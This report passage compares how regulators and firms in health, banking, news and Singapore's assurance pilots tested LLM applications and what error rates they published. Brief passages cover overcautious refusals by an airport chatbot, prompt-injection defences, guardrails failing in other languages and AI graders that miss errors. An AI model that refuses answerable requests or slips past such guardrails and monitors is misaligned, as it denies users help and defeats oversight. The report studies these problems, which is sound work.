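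Participants gave weight to disclaimers and careful wording when they discussed purpose in the abstract, but they judged a concrete product mostly by what it did. They did not agree on exactly when Nu would become a medical device.

The evidence from Numan comes only from discussion. A planned live demonstration failed for technical reasons, some of the versions discussed were hypothetical, and nobody measured what Nu tells patients. The exercise shows how informed people apply a rule, but not how often a model crosses the line that the rule sets. Still, harmless features can add up in the same way outside medicine. A bank's chatbot that explains products, sees a customer's balance and remembers their plans might come close to giving financial advice.

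The Airlock also considered whether evidence for one purpose can support another. Octopath, from University College London, finds features such as dividing cells in images of tumour tissue. Its developers reported similar accuracy in breast cancer, neuroendocrine tumours and melanoma, and asked whether they could reuse some of their evidence when extending the product to new tissues. Representatives of Approved Bodies, the organisations that assess higher-risk devices before sale, replied that current practice typically requires new clinical evidence for each type of tissue because the cells' surroundings differ. The discussion was short, and some participants wanted more time. Still, these assessors were reluctant to apply results from one tissue to another within the same product, which is a far smaller step than applying results from healthcare to banking.

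### When the model changes underneath the product

Device rules also rely on makers knowing when their products change. The UK's requirements for monitoring products after sale treat a change in performance as a distinct event that someone can detect. Firms in Phase 2 told the MHRA that a model from another company can change what their product does without a discrete update for them to log. This is testimony from firms that build such products, and they did not supply a measured example.

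NHS England, which runs England's health service, tested an easier case, in which everyone knows the model has been updated. Its Safe Summarisation tool uses an LLM to summarise the notes from a patient's hospital stay. The team compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same artificial notes. The newer model's summaries were more complete and more concise but less readable, apparently because they contained more information. The other measures showed no significant difference. A hospital would want to know about the loss of readability before its doctors started using the new model.

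The team had less success detecting gradual change. It introduced an unfamiliar disease halfway through a four-week series of artificial notes, but its monitoring did not detect the change. This is partly good news, because the LLM could work out enough from the surrounding text to summarise the notes anyway. But the LLM that graded the summaries had no more information about the disease than the one that wrote them, so it might also have missed a mistake. The scores fell only after the testers removed the symptoms and other clues from the notes. NHS England concluded in MHRA's case study report that watching for unusual inputs and collecting quick feedback from users would work better.

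This experiment changed the notes, not the model, so it is only indirect evidence about silent model updates. But it suggests that a grader with the same blind spots as the product is bad at detecting the product's failures, which fits Philips's experience in the pilot phase.

One proposed solution is a predetermined change control plan. The maker lists the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass and the conditions for reversing it, and an assessor approves the list in advance. NHS England's plan included swapping the underlying model. While the Phase 2 results were being written up, the government published draft rules that would give such plans legal force, but only for products an Approved Body oversees. TORTUS is a Class I device and Safe Summarisation is meant to become one, so neither would qualify, although both depend on LLMs. Such a plan also works only for changes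 the maker knows about.

The problem comes partly from how developers supply models and partly from the rules, and very little of it is specific to health. If a developer changes a model that a hospital supplier and a bank both use, both products may change on the same day. The bank couldn't use NHS England's results to predict how its chatbot would change, because the new model might make hospital summaries harder to read but not short answers about fees.

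### Reviewers who stop checking

TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and most of the other products rely on a person to catch the software's errors. The MHRA warns that this protection may weaken over time. A clinician sees few errors at a precision of 0.989, and workshop participants expected clinicians to read less carefully as they came to trust the product. Clinicians would then be more likely to miss the remaining errors. If so, a trial of a few months, with reviewers who are new to the product and know they are being studied, would overestimate how well human review works a year later.

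This forecast is plausible, but Phase 2 did not measure it. NHS England planned to look for signs of over-reliance and then dropped the test, partly because its tool had no established users. In a related project, it tracked how much clinicians edited a summary before accepting it. Clinicians might edit less because they are tired or because the summaries are better, and only a longer study could show which.

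In the pilot phase, FAMOS tracked how often staff at two hospitals, in Leeds and Glasgow, agreed with AI that reads chest X-rays. Based on a review of 180 reports, MHRA describes a pattern of over-reliance at one hospital and lists fatigue, time pressure, distraction and experience among the causes. The sample was small, and the final analysis was unfinished when MHRA published. High agreement also doesn't necessarily show over-reliance, because staff should agree with the AI when it is right.

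Some experts wanted automatic transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians at the Phase 2 discussions admitted that they couldn't guarantee that accuracy themselves. Even if a reviewer misses an occasional AI error, patients may still end up with better notes than they had before, depending on how serious the missed errors are.

Reviewers' fading attention is a property of the application, because the reviewer is part of it. People probably become less attentive wherever they check a reliable machine, so a bank or a newsroom would be wise to expect it. How fast attention fades will depend on workload and on what the reviewer stands to lose, so each organisation would have to measure it for itself. The easiest way might be to record review times and edits from the first day as a baseline.

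### Products outside the MHRA's remit

The MHRA has no power over a product that isn't a medical device, even if patients use it every day. Numan itself classes Nu as such a product. If Nu's features gradually gave it a medical purpose, Numan would be responsible for noticing, and the MHRA accepts that regulators may not see such a shift until a product is in wide use. Oversight is also thin for products that only just count as medical devices. Nobody verifies the purpose that the maker of a Class I device declares when the product enters the market. Experts advising the Airlock suggested that the MHRA publish these declarations, which would at least let buyers and competitors compare them with what the products do.

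The details of this lesson about the rules apply only to UK device law. More generally, a regulator's authority depends on a label, but the label doesn't change what the model can do. This problem also affects products that no regulator covers.

### A trial in which the AI influenced care

None of the Airlock's tests could show whether patients did better or worse, because no product's output affected their treatment. A study in Nairobi tested a tool whose output could affect treatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan company that worked with OpenAI on the study. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that used an OpenAI model to check their records during the visit and warn them of possible mistakes, and others worked without it.

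Independent doctors then rated a sample of the visits from written records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. The tool also prompted clinicians to write fuller records, which may explain part of the improvement in the ratings.

This is much stronger evidence of benefit than anything from the Airlock because it measures what clinicians did as well as what the software wrote, but the result is no easier to transfer. Korom and colleagues attribute it partly to a tool that fitted the clinics' way of working and to an active effort to get clinicians to use it. Other clinics that installed the same software without that effort might see a smaller gain. A bank using the same model could learn from this study that the model's warnings can improve professionals'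 decisions, but not whether its own staff would heed them.

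## Finance and media pilots: what was measured and what was not

TORTUS's maker counted the unsupported statements in the product's notes and published the result. Banks have piloted similar technology, but they have mostly published results on time saved and user satisfaction. In the news industry's largest study, broadcasters put questions to AI products they did not control and counted the mistakes.

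### Hong Kong's banking sandbox

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, runs its GenA.I. Sandbox with Cyberport, a technology park that supplies the computing power. According to the HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry*, the first cohort had 15 use cases from ten banks, chosen from more than 40 proposals. Some banks tested tools that draft suspicious-transaction reports, which banks file when they suspect money laundering. Others tested customer chatbots or tools for credit assessment or fraud detection.

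The HKMA chose proposals for their novelty, technical complexity, likely value to the industry and fair use of the shared computers. Those criteria favour ambitious products, regardless of how much harm they could do if they failed.

The main results are easy to quote and hard to interpret:

| Published result | What the HKMA leaves out |
|---|---|
| Suspicious-transaction reports and case narratives took 30% to 80% less time to prepare | Whether that time includes checking the draft |
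| Processing a memo took about five minutes instead of a day | How many memos contained errors |
| High-quality outputs took 60% less time than manual work | How the bank judged quality |
| Users rated 86% of outputs favourably | How many outputs they rated, and what was wrong with the rest |
| Users rated over 70% of credit assessments as valuable references | Whether the assessments were correct |

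A "50% reduction" in the time it takes to draft a report doesn't show whether anyone checked the drafts. Suppose a report used to take 100 minutes to draft and now takes 50. If an investigator then spends 30 minutes checking the draft for invented details, the bank has saved 20 minutes. If nobody checks, it has saved 50 but may be sending the authorities false information about a customer.

The HKMA states that quality held steady or improved as the work got faster, but it doesn't publish the measurements behind that claim. Its report is a summary, and nine of the ten banks issued their own fact sheets or reports, so the banks may have measured things that the summary leaves out.

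One bank did publish scores for the quality of its text. It adapted Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, to write suspicious-transaction reports, and scored the drafts with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a text's wording matches a version written by a person, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored below 0.02 with careful instructions and a few examples, and above 0.86 after the bank fine-tuned it on 1,000 annotated narratives.

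Fine-tuning clearly taught the model to write in the bank's style, but it is less clear that the drafts were accurate. A draft that swapped the sender and recipient of a payment would accuse the wrong person, yet it would lose very little on either score because nearly all the words would be right. A clinic that graded notes by how closely they resembled a doctor's would have the same problem, since "no known allergies" and "known allergies" differ by one word.

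Another bank trained a small model to find investment opportunities in financial news. A large model wrote the worked examples for its training, and a large model also evaluated the results on 500 test articles, rating the final version better than the previous one about 70% of the time. The bank also calculated "hit rates" by comparing the small model's answers with a large model's analysis. These results show that a small model can learn to imitate a large one, but not that either gives good investment advice. If the large model's analysis of an industry was wrong, the small model would score well for repeating the error.

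### Hallucination, bias and security

The HKMA devotes a long chapter to what can go wrong and lists "hallucination rate" among the measures a bank might use for a chatbot, but it gives no hallucination rate for any product. It also gives no result for the one bias test it describes in detail, and no figure for how often an attack got past a bank's defences.

The chapter is more useful as a description of methods. Many of the banks' measures against hallucination restrict what the model can draw on. In one example, a chatbot is instructed to answer only from the product information supplied, and to refer the customer to a phone line if the answer isn't there. Other instructions require the model to list the sentences that support its answer. Several banks also used retrieval-augmented generation, the technique behind SmartGuideline in the Airlock.

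A stricter chatbot will probably invent less but, like SmartGuideline's early version, leave more questions unanswered. A bank deciding how strict to make its chatbot would want to know how often each happens, but the HKMA reports neither rate.

One bank used a low temperature, between 0.1 and 0.3, for a chatbot that answered questions about the bank's products. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a language model picks an unlikely next word. A low temperature makes answers more consistent, but if the most likely answer is wrong, customers will get the same wrong answer nearly every time.

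Another bank found that product names in its training data were causing the model to make mistakes. It trained the model to write a placeholder instead, which ordinary software replaced with the right name from a live database. A clinic could use the same method for a medicine already on the patient's record. It wouldn't help with a dose the doctor mentions for the first time, because no database contains it yet.

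Banks generally found that instructions alone did not produce reliable answers and that they had to add retrieval or fine-tuning. This finding is plausible and useful to other industries, but without figures for each measure, another firm can't tell which is worth paying for. The banks could have found out by switching the measures on and off one at a time, as TORTUS's maker did with its safeguards.

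A bank used AI to match news and records to its customers. The model could answer "relevant", "irrelevant" or "not sure", but it often answered "not sure" in the wrong cases because it had seen too few ambiguous examples. The bank set a threshold for uncertainty, sent cases beyond it to compliance staff, and used their decisions to improve the model. Any organisation with expert reviewers could copy this, but it would need to reset the threshold for its own use, since missing an allergy can do more harm than missing a news story.

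The bias test is also easy to describe and reuse. The bank wrote pairs of questions that differed only in one personal attribute, such as age, gender or nationality, and put them to its chatbot. It then masked those attributes in the answers and compared each pair for wording, meaning, clarity and tone, assessing more than 500 results.

A bank can reasonably expect the two answers to match in most cases, because a customer's nationality shouldn't change the explanation of a card fee. In medicine, the right answer often depends on age or sex. A clinic that used the test would need doctors to decide which differences between answers were justified, and a high similarity score could mean that the model had ignored a patient's age or sex when it mattered.

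One of the bank's proposed remedies, a filter that would rewrite certain questions before they reached the model, has a related flaw. In the HKMA's example, "Is this product suitable for an elderly retiree?" becomes a question about someone with a low tolerance for risk and a fixed income. The rewritten question doesn't mention age, but it already contains the assumption that old people are cautious and live on fixed incomes.

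Bank testers also found that a small trial model performed unevenly across languages. They had written its training questions in English, so they then translated the whole set into Traditional and Simplified Chinese to balance it. A failure rate measured in one language may therefore not hold in another, even for the same product.

The HKMA lists defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that the model mistakes for instructions. Banks can reject questions outside the product's scope, keep the system's instructions separate from what the user types, and have a second model screen each request. The list would be a good starting point for a hospital or a newsroom, but it doesn't show whether the defences work.

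### AI that checks AI

For the second cohort, HKMA (2025) selected 27 use cases from 20 banks and planned to start trials in early 2026. The cohort's main theme is "A.I. vs A.I.", in which one AI system checks another's output. Several participants planned to attack their own systems with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, voices or videos.

The Philips and NHS England tests in the Airlock gave reasons to be wary of AI graders, which appeal to banks that produce more text than their staff can read. The Hong Kong trials could add a lot to this evidence if the banks had experts mark a sample of the outputs the AI checked and published how often it missed an error. A rise in the share of outputs that pass the AI check would be much weaker evidence, since a lenient checker would also produce it.

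### AI Live Testing in the UK

The FCA runs AI Live Testing alongside its original fintech sandbox. The scheme is for firms that have a working prototype and intend to launch it soon. The first cohort of seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, started in October 2025. The second cohort of eight, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April 2026 (FCA, 2026). Their products include support for people choosing investments, explanations of credit scores, payments made by AI agents, and checks for money laundering.

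Advai, a London company that specialises in automated AI testing, is the FCA's technical partner. This may be an advantage over the Airlock, where the makers ran every virtual and real-world test themselves. Firms go through a discovery phase, agree a testing framework, and then test the system and evaluate it jointly.

The FCA assesses the AI system, which includes the model, the setting in which the firm uses it, human oversight, and controls on inputs and outputs (Towers, 2026, *AI Live Testing*). It has decided not to test the underlying models separately. Towers, who heads an analytics department at the FCA, argues that the risks and benefits of a use "can only ever be understood in the context of its specific use case".

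This is largely right about risk, and it suits a regulator whose job is to protect a particular firm's customers, but it is too strong as a general claim. For example, if a model tends to invent a refund policy when it can't find one, a bank would benefit from knowing that before it designed anything.

Firms had already told the FCA how little they know about models from other companies. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses, 15 from regulated firms. Some respondents complained that suppliers would not disclose known biases or margins of error, and that large models kept changing without users seeing it. Some noted that firms therefore tended to rely on models built in-house. A few wanted AI Live Testing to work out what a firm must do when its supplier won't provide enough information. These are the respondents'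 views, not the regulator's findings, but they closely match what firms told the MHRA.

Respondents also asked what level of accuracy would be good enough, for example 90% or 95%, but no single figure would suit every use. If one payment in 1,000 is suspicious, a system that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate but catches none of the suspicious payments. A fraud team needs to know what share of suspicious payments the system catches and how many honest customers it flags. A firm that explains credit scores needs to know how often an explanation is wrong and how badly it could mislead someone. An average across the cohort would mean little, especially since the products range from small language models to agents that make payments.

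The second cohort is due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Its usefulness to other sectors will depend on whether it includes failure rates for each product and kind of case, and whether anyone recorded what the models produced before controls and staff corrected it. Even then, the results will come only from firms that were ready to launch. A bank that abandoned its prototype because the model kept making things up would not have applied, and its experience might be the most useful to a hospital.

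In the meantime, the FCA published its promised guidance on good and poor practice, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October. The examples come from AI Live Testing, other FCA schemes and ordinary supervision. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the guidance mainly covers the treatment of customers, governance, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep working when something breaks). Firms had found it hard to see how existing rules applied to AI, and the FCA does not plan to write new ones.

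The guidance also warns about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). That concern also applies to hospitals and newsrooms, though for banks it is partly about financial stability. Much of the rest of the guidance depends on duties that only financial firms have.

Lawyers told Law360, in *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, that the FCA had found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms, and they expect tougher supervision to follow. The number of firms doesn't show how often their products go wrong, and poor governance at a firm doesn't necessarily mean its AI gives bad answers.

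### The broadcasters' study

In the news study, the testers chose the questions and judged the answers without the developers' involvement. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised it with 22 public media organisations in 18 countries. Each organisation put the same 30 current affairs questions, which came from real audiences, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages altogether (BBC/EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). Journalists then assessed 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of fact from opinion, added editorial comment, and context.

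Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least one issue, significant or minor. The most common problem was sourcing, which included answers with no source and claims that the cited source did not support.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
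| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%. Journalists rated 20% of all answers as having significant accuracy problems, so the much-quoted 45% is not the share of answers that were false.

One Gemini answer combined several faults. Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as a serious source and altered a quotation from it. Its link led to another news organisation's video, which contained none of the information in the answer.

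Each of these assistants is also an application that combines a model with a search tool, instructions and a way of displaying sources, and the study could not separate the effects of these parts. Microsoft built Copilot largely on models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, yet Copilot and ChatGPT differed noticeably on sourcing. Different model versions may explain the gap, but so could different search tools and instructions. A hospital supplier that uses a Gemini model with its own documents should therefore not expect 72% of its answers to have sourcing problems.

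The design may have affected the figures too. The testers asked each assistant to use their own organisation's material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. The instruction might have led an assistant to credit a broadcaster with something it never published, or it might have helped by pointing to a reliable source. The judges worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for readers, and the EBU is pressing regulators to act against inaccurate AI answers. An independent repeat would therefore be useful, though a link to the wrong article is a fairly objective fault.

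Unlike the HKMA, the broadcasters published results by type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 football World Cup. The assistants did worst with fast-moving news, complicated timelines and disputed opinions.

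Other organisations can use those rates to adjust for their own mix of questions. On average, about 44% of answers to the six worst questions had significant issues, compared with about 15% for the six best. If 80% of an outlet's readers asked questions like the six best and the rest asked questions like the six worst, we would expect significant issues in about 21% of answers. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 38%. This is only a rough guide, because picking the best and worst questions after seeing the results exaggerates the difference between them.

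If the pattern holds more generally, a bank's chatbot may do well on questions about a fixed fee but badly on questions about an interest rate that changed that morning, so it would be sensible to test the two separately.

### Later tests of chatbots

The assistants have improved, at least for the BBC, where the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in its earlier, smaller study to 37% in the later one. Gizmodo reports that Gemini improved most on accuracy but not at all on sourcing, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. The method also changed somewhat between the studies, so better products may not explain the whole fall.

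The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis when it released the international results (EBU, 2025). In July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The broadcasters collected the answers behind the figures in May and June 2025. The companies have since replaced the models that produced those answers, so the percentages are now best used as a guide to which faults to look for.

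In August 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the false premise.

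*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Language models also write those summaries, so this is another sign that the product around a model matters. The result doesn't contradict the broadcasters' study, because rejecting a well-known lie is a different task from explaining a complicated story and citing it properly. NPR also compared chatbots with search engines, which the broadcasters' study did not. That comparison matters because a user who gives up a chatbot will look for the answer somewhere else, and that source may be worse.

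*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that could make conspiracy theories seem more legitimate. A test that checked only individual facts would have missed these failures, and so would TORTUS's precision score.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a series of reports on chatbots by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Regular testing would suit chatbots because they change often, provided testers keep some questions constant and add new ones that developers haven't seen.

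### What other sectors can use

Hong Kong's 86% favourable ratings and the broadcasters' 45% don't show that AI works better in banks, because the tasks and the judges were different. A bank employee might rate a draft favourably because it saved an hour, despite a small error that a journalist would have recorded. The same output could count towards both the banks' 86% and the broadcasters' 81% of answers with some kind of issue.

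The bank pilots tested products with narrow jobs, often with a fixed set of documents and a trained employee reviewing the output. A hospital that wants to speed up its paperwork can learn from these pilots that such products are feasible and which engineering methods to try, but it can't use them to estimate how many errors its own staff would have to catch. The banks' fine-tuning also makes the results harder to transfer, because a model trained to write suspicious-transaction reports is not quite the model the hospital would buy.

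The broadcasters tested assistants that anyone can ask about anything, with no expert checking the answers first. Their results are a warning to any organisation whose staff use such an assistant directly, as when a doctor asks ChatGPT about a drug. The results are much less informative about a chatbot that can only read one bank's product terms.

Hong Kong banks had their chatbots cite the document and paragraph behind each answer, and the HKMA reports that this let customers and staff confirm that an answer was not a hallucination. Yet the broadcasters repeatedly found citations that did not support the claims attached to them. Such citations should be rarer when a chatbot draws on a bank's small, well-organised document collection, but the HKMA doesn't publish how often the cited paragraph supported the answer. Any organisation that relies on citations could check a sample by hand in a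 few days.

A bank could also copy the broadcasters' whole design. Its customers are probably already asking general assistants about its fees and mortgage terms, and the bank, unlike most of them, knows the right answers. It could ask the assistant 30 common questions, mark the replies and repeat the exercise every few months without the developer's permission. A hospital could do the same with its advice to patients. The published BBC/EBU toolkit includes a list of error types, several of which apply to any subject, such as unverifiable claims about sources, an over-confident tone, and answers that change with the wording of a question. A bank would have to replace the error types about journalistic ethics with its own rules on financial advice.

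Neither design measures the eventual effects. The HKMA's outcome figures don't show whether faster suspicious-transaction reports help the authorities catch more money launderers. The broadcasters counted faulty answers but didn't measure what readers came to believe. In a separate BBC survey, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. If they do, some of the harm falls on a publisher who never agreed to take part, and a pilot that surveys only a product's users would not detect it.

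A news outlet testing its own assistant could combine the two methods. Journalists could mark a sample of answers against the broadcasters' five criteria, before and after an editor corrected them, while the outlet recorded how long the editing took. Other industries would learn something about the model from the marks for the uncorrected answers, and the outlet would learn whether the time saved was worth the remaining errors.

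## What pilots in different industries found in common

The AI Airlock, the banking sandboxes and the broadcasters' study each covered one industry. In February 2025, AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), began a pilot that covered ten industries. All participants followed the same rules, so their experience is useful for finding lessons that don't depend on the industry.

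### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

The AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Twelve of the applications were for an organisation's own staff and five were for customers or the public (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). Twelve of the 17 had a human in the loop, meaning a person took part in the normal workflow, usually by reviewing the application's output. Nine were fully in production, seven were available to a limited group, and one was still in testing.

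Outside firms had to test the applications themselves, not just the underlying models. The foundation wanted to learn how organisations chose which risks to test, how the testing firms measured them, and what got in the way, but it did not ask to see the results. The pilot therefore produced a lot of evidence about testing but did not show how often the 17 applications failed overall.

The foundation drew four recommendations from the exercise:

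- Test what matters. An organisation should work out which risks its own use of AI creates before it chooses any tests.
- Don't expect test data to be fit for purpose. People, often with help from AI, have to create realistic, hostile and unusual cases.
- Look under the hood. Testers should check the steps inside an application as well as its final output.
- Use LLMs as judges, but with skill and caution. Human experts can't mark every answer, but they have to check the AI that marks in their place.

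### Why testers rarely used benchmarks

A benchmark tests every product with the same prompts and scoring criteria. Testers used benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications, mainly for risks that are similar across products, such as toxic content or leaked data. They couldn't use a benchmark to check whether a chatbot had answered correctly from a company's internal documents, because the people who wrote the benchmark had never seen those documents.

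The testing firm AIDX ran generic content-safety benchmarks on the health chatbot of Synapxe, a Singaporean organisation. But one lesson in the case study from AI Verify Foundation (2025) is that fixed or universal test sets do not capture how real applications behave in their own settings.

Participants reported difficulty finding or creating suitable data for application-specific tests in 13 of the 17 cases. Most testers also ran only a few hundred test cases, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 independent prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that the co-founder of Guardrails AI, a testing firm, gives in the pilot's report. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one failure is only 63%.

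### The argument for testing applications first

AI Verify Foundation argues that most AI testing work has focused on the safety of models and should shift towards the reliability of the applications built on them. Its two reasons are context and complexity.

The argument from context resembles Pinacho-Davidson's point that risk depends on where a model is used. Two chatbots in the pilot show that the same behaviour can be a success in one application and a failure in another. Synapxe's testers scored its health chatbot on how well it blocked requests that its policy ruled out, while Changi Airport's testers counted how often its concierge chatbot refused requests that it should have answered. If a developer made a model more cautious, a health chatbot built on it might improve while an airport chatbot got worse, so a single score for the model's caution would not be enough for both organisations.

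Some risks are hard for outsiders to notice. Fourtitude, which builds customer service chatbots for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried most about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities there. A developer in another country would be unlikely to test for all of them.

The argument from complexity is that an application connects the model to databases, search tools and other software, and each connection can fail. If a search tool retrieves last year's price list, even a perfect model will quote the wrong price, and testing the model alone would not reveal the fault.

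Testing the application is also practical because it finds faults that the organisation can act on. A hospital or a bank can rewrite its instructions, add a filter or change who reviews the output, but it usually can't retrain the model. The foundation accepts that model testing is necessary and argues only that it is not enough. The FCA went further and decided not to test models separately in AI Live Testing.

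### One method in a hospital and an anti-money-laundering tool

Two of the pilot's case studies used the same basic method. The testers listed the facts an AI-written text had to get right, established the correct answers, extracted the facts from the text, and used ordinary code to compare them with the correct answers.

At Changi General Hospital, an application reads colonoscopy and tissue sample reports, extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of any polyps, and recommends when the patient should return. Its recommendations should follow a set of American guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the testing firm SoftServe tested the application on about 100 anonymised reports for which clinicians had supplied the correct facts and recommendations. SoftServe first compared the application's facts and recommendations with the clinicians'.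 It then turned the guidelines into code to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted.

The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential but reported that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. This can happen because several criteria may lead to the same advice. For example, if one large polyp is enough to warrant an early return visit, miscounting the small ones makes no difference. With another patient, the same miscount could change the advice. Testing only the recommendations would have missed these errors. SoftServe's code also left out some unusual cases.

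The hospital hoped to eventually use the application widely without a person checking every summary, but a hundred reports are too few to support that. Even if the application had made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, according to the rule of three.

In the finance case, the software company Tookitaki's tool FinMate helps investigators at financial firms look into possible money laundering. It writes a narrative explaining each alert and answers questions through a chatbot. According to AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025), the testing firm Resaro had no real client data, so it tested 400 narratives written from artificial alerts. Half were in English and a quarter in Mandarin. For the remaining quarter, Resaro deliberately added errors to the data, such as spelling mistakes or negative ages.

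An LLM extracted the amounts, dates and names from each narrative, and code compared them with the original alert. Resaro measured precision (the share of stated facts that were correct) and recall (the share of required facts that the narrative included). Recall would reveal omissions, which TORTUS's precision score could not detect.

This method should also be better than the Hong Kong bank's wording scores at catching a draft that swaps the sender and recipient of a payment, but only if the testers define the fact to include who sent the money. If the code checks only that both names appear, the draft will pass.

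Resaro also asked the chatbot 300 questions, including some that broke company policy, such as requests for other customers' personal data. The hospital's application had no equivalent test because it summarises reports and doesn't answer questions.

Each organisation could borrow a test from the other. The hospital could add errors to its reports to see how the application handles them, and Tookitaki could check whether a narrative's conclusion follows from its facts. Their scores would be much less useful to each other, even if they were public, because the texts, the errors that matter and the models are different. The hospital used a fine-tuned version of Claude, while the FinMate tests ran on Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B.

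Reusing a method can still take a lot of work. The hospital's test took about 30 hours of staff time and FinMate's about 150. A test of Standard Chartered's tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients took about 620, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025). Testers spent part of that time turning the bank's requirements into instructions for an LLM judge, and another bank would have to repeat that work with its own rules.

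### The successor sandbox

In July 2025, IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, with rounds of testing that last up to three months (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026). It is much looser than the FCA's regulatory sandbox. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) explains that participants can test without involving a regulator, and that those who do involve one should not expect certification. Participants must publish how they tested the application but need not publish the results.

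By May 2026 the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) counts them from February 2025, so the 30 appear to be the pilot's 17 applications plus 13 new ones.

One of the new cases is a voice chatbot that plays a patient so that medical students can practise their questions. The testers asked it the same 29 questions in a warm, a neutral and a curt voice, and it behaved the same way each time. That is a flaw in a simulated patient, but it might be desirable in a bank's chatbot that deals with angry customers. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* also reports that fixing one fault sometimes caused another. For example, the software that handles English and Chinese became less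 stable after an update. Any organisation that repairs an application should therefore rerun all its tests, not just the one that failed.

Fourtitude returned to test a customer service chatbot with another firm, Dynamo AI. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* (2025) reports that they concluded organisations can't "copy-paste" guardrails from one context to another. This supports the argument from context, but it is one team's experience, and Dynamo AI did not publish a comparison of the same guardrail in two settings.

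Google and several Singaporean agencies ran a separate sandbox for AI agents that operate a computer on their own. In one trial, an agent tested government chatbots for safety. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes the agent as reliable but "not entirely error free", and its summary gives no error rate.

### How far the argument from context goes

At least one kind of fault turned up in several industries, but failure rates may not carry over from one application to another. If risk depends as heavily on context as the foundation argues, a failure rate from one application should be of little use to another, and the hospital and FinMate fit that prediction.

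Testers of a manufacturer's staff chatbot warned that guardrails that work in English can fail in Chinese (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* reports that a Thai banking group's staff assistant was also less safe in some languages than in others, and sometimes seemed safe only because it had not understood the question. A trial model at a bank in Hong Kong also performed unevenly across languages.

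Vulcan, which sells guardrails, tested both the manufacturer's chatbot and the Thai assistant, so these findings are not fully independent. The cause could also differ between applications. Still, models generally learn from much more English than Thai or Chinese, which would explain why the problem recurs. A hospital whose patients speak several languages would have good reason to test in each language, though it couldn't predict from these results how large the difference will be.

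The foundation's practice also suggests that applications share many risks. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* sets out methods for five risks that any such application might have. It originally covered four: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to hostile prompts. A shared kit would be of little use if every application failed in its own way. The same types of failure seem to recur across industries, but how often they occur and how much harm they do depend on the application.

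The pilot could have tested this idea directly. Suppose three of the 17 applications used the same model, and all three invented dates. Only someone who had seen all three sets of results could notice the shared fault, and the foundation had chosen not to look at them. Confidentiality probably made it easier to recruit participants, since few banks would want to publish the faults in a product they already use. But testers could have reported each type of fault and the model version to the foundation without naming the organisation, which would have protected participants and still revealed any shared faults.

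### The pilots compared

| Pilot | Number chosen | What was tested | What testers counted | Failure rates published? | Underlying model named? | Main lessons |
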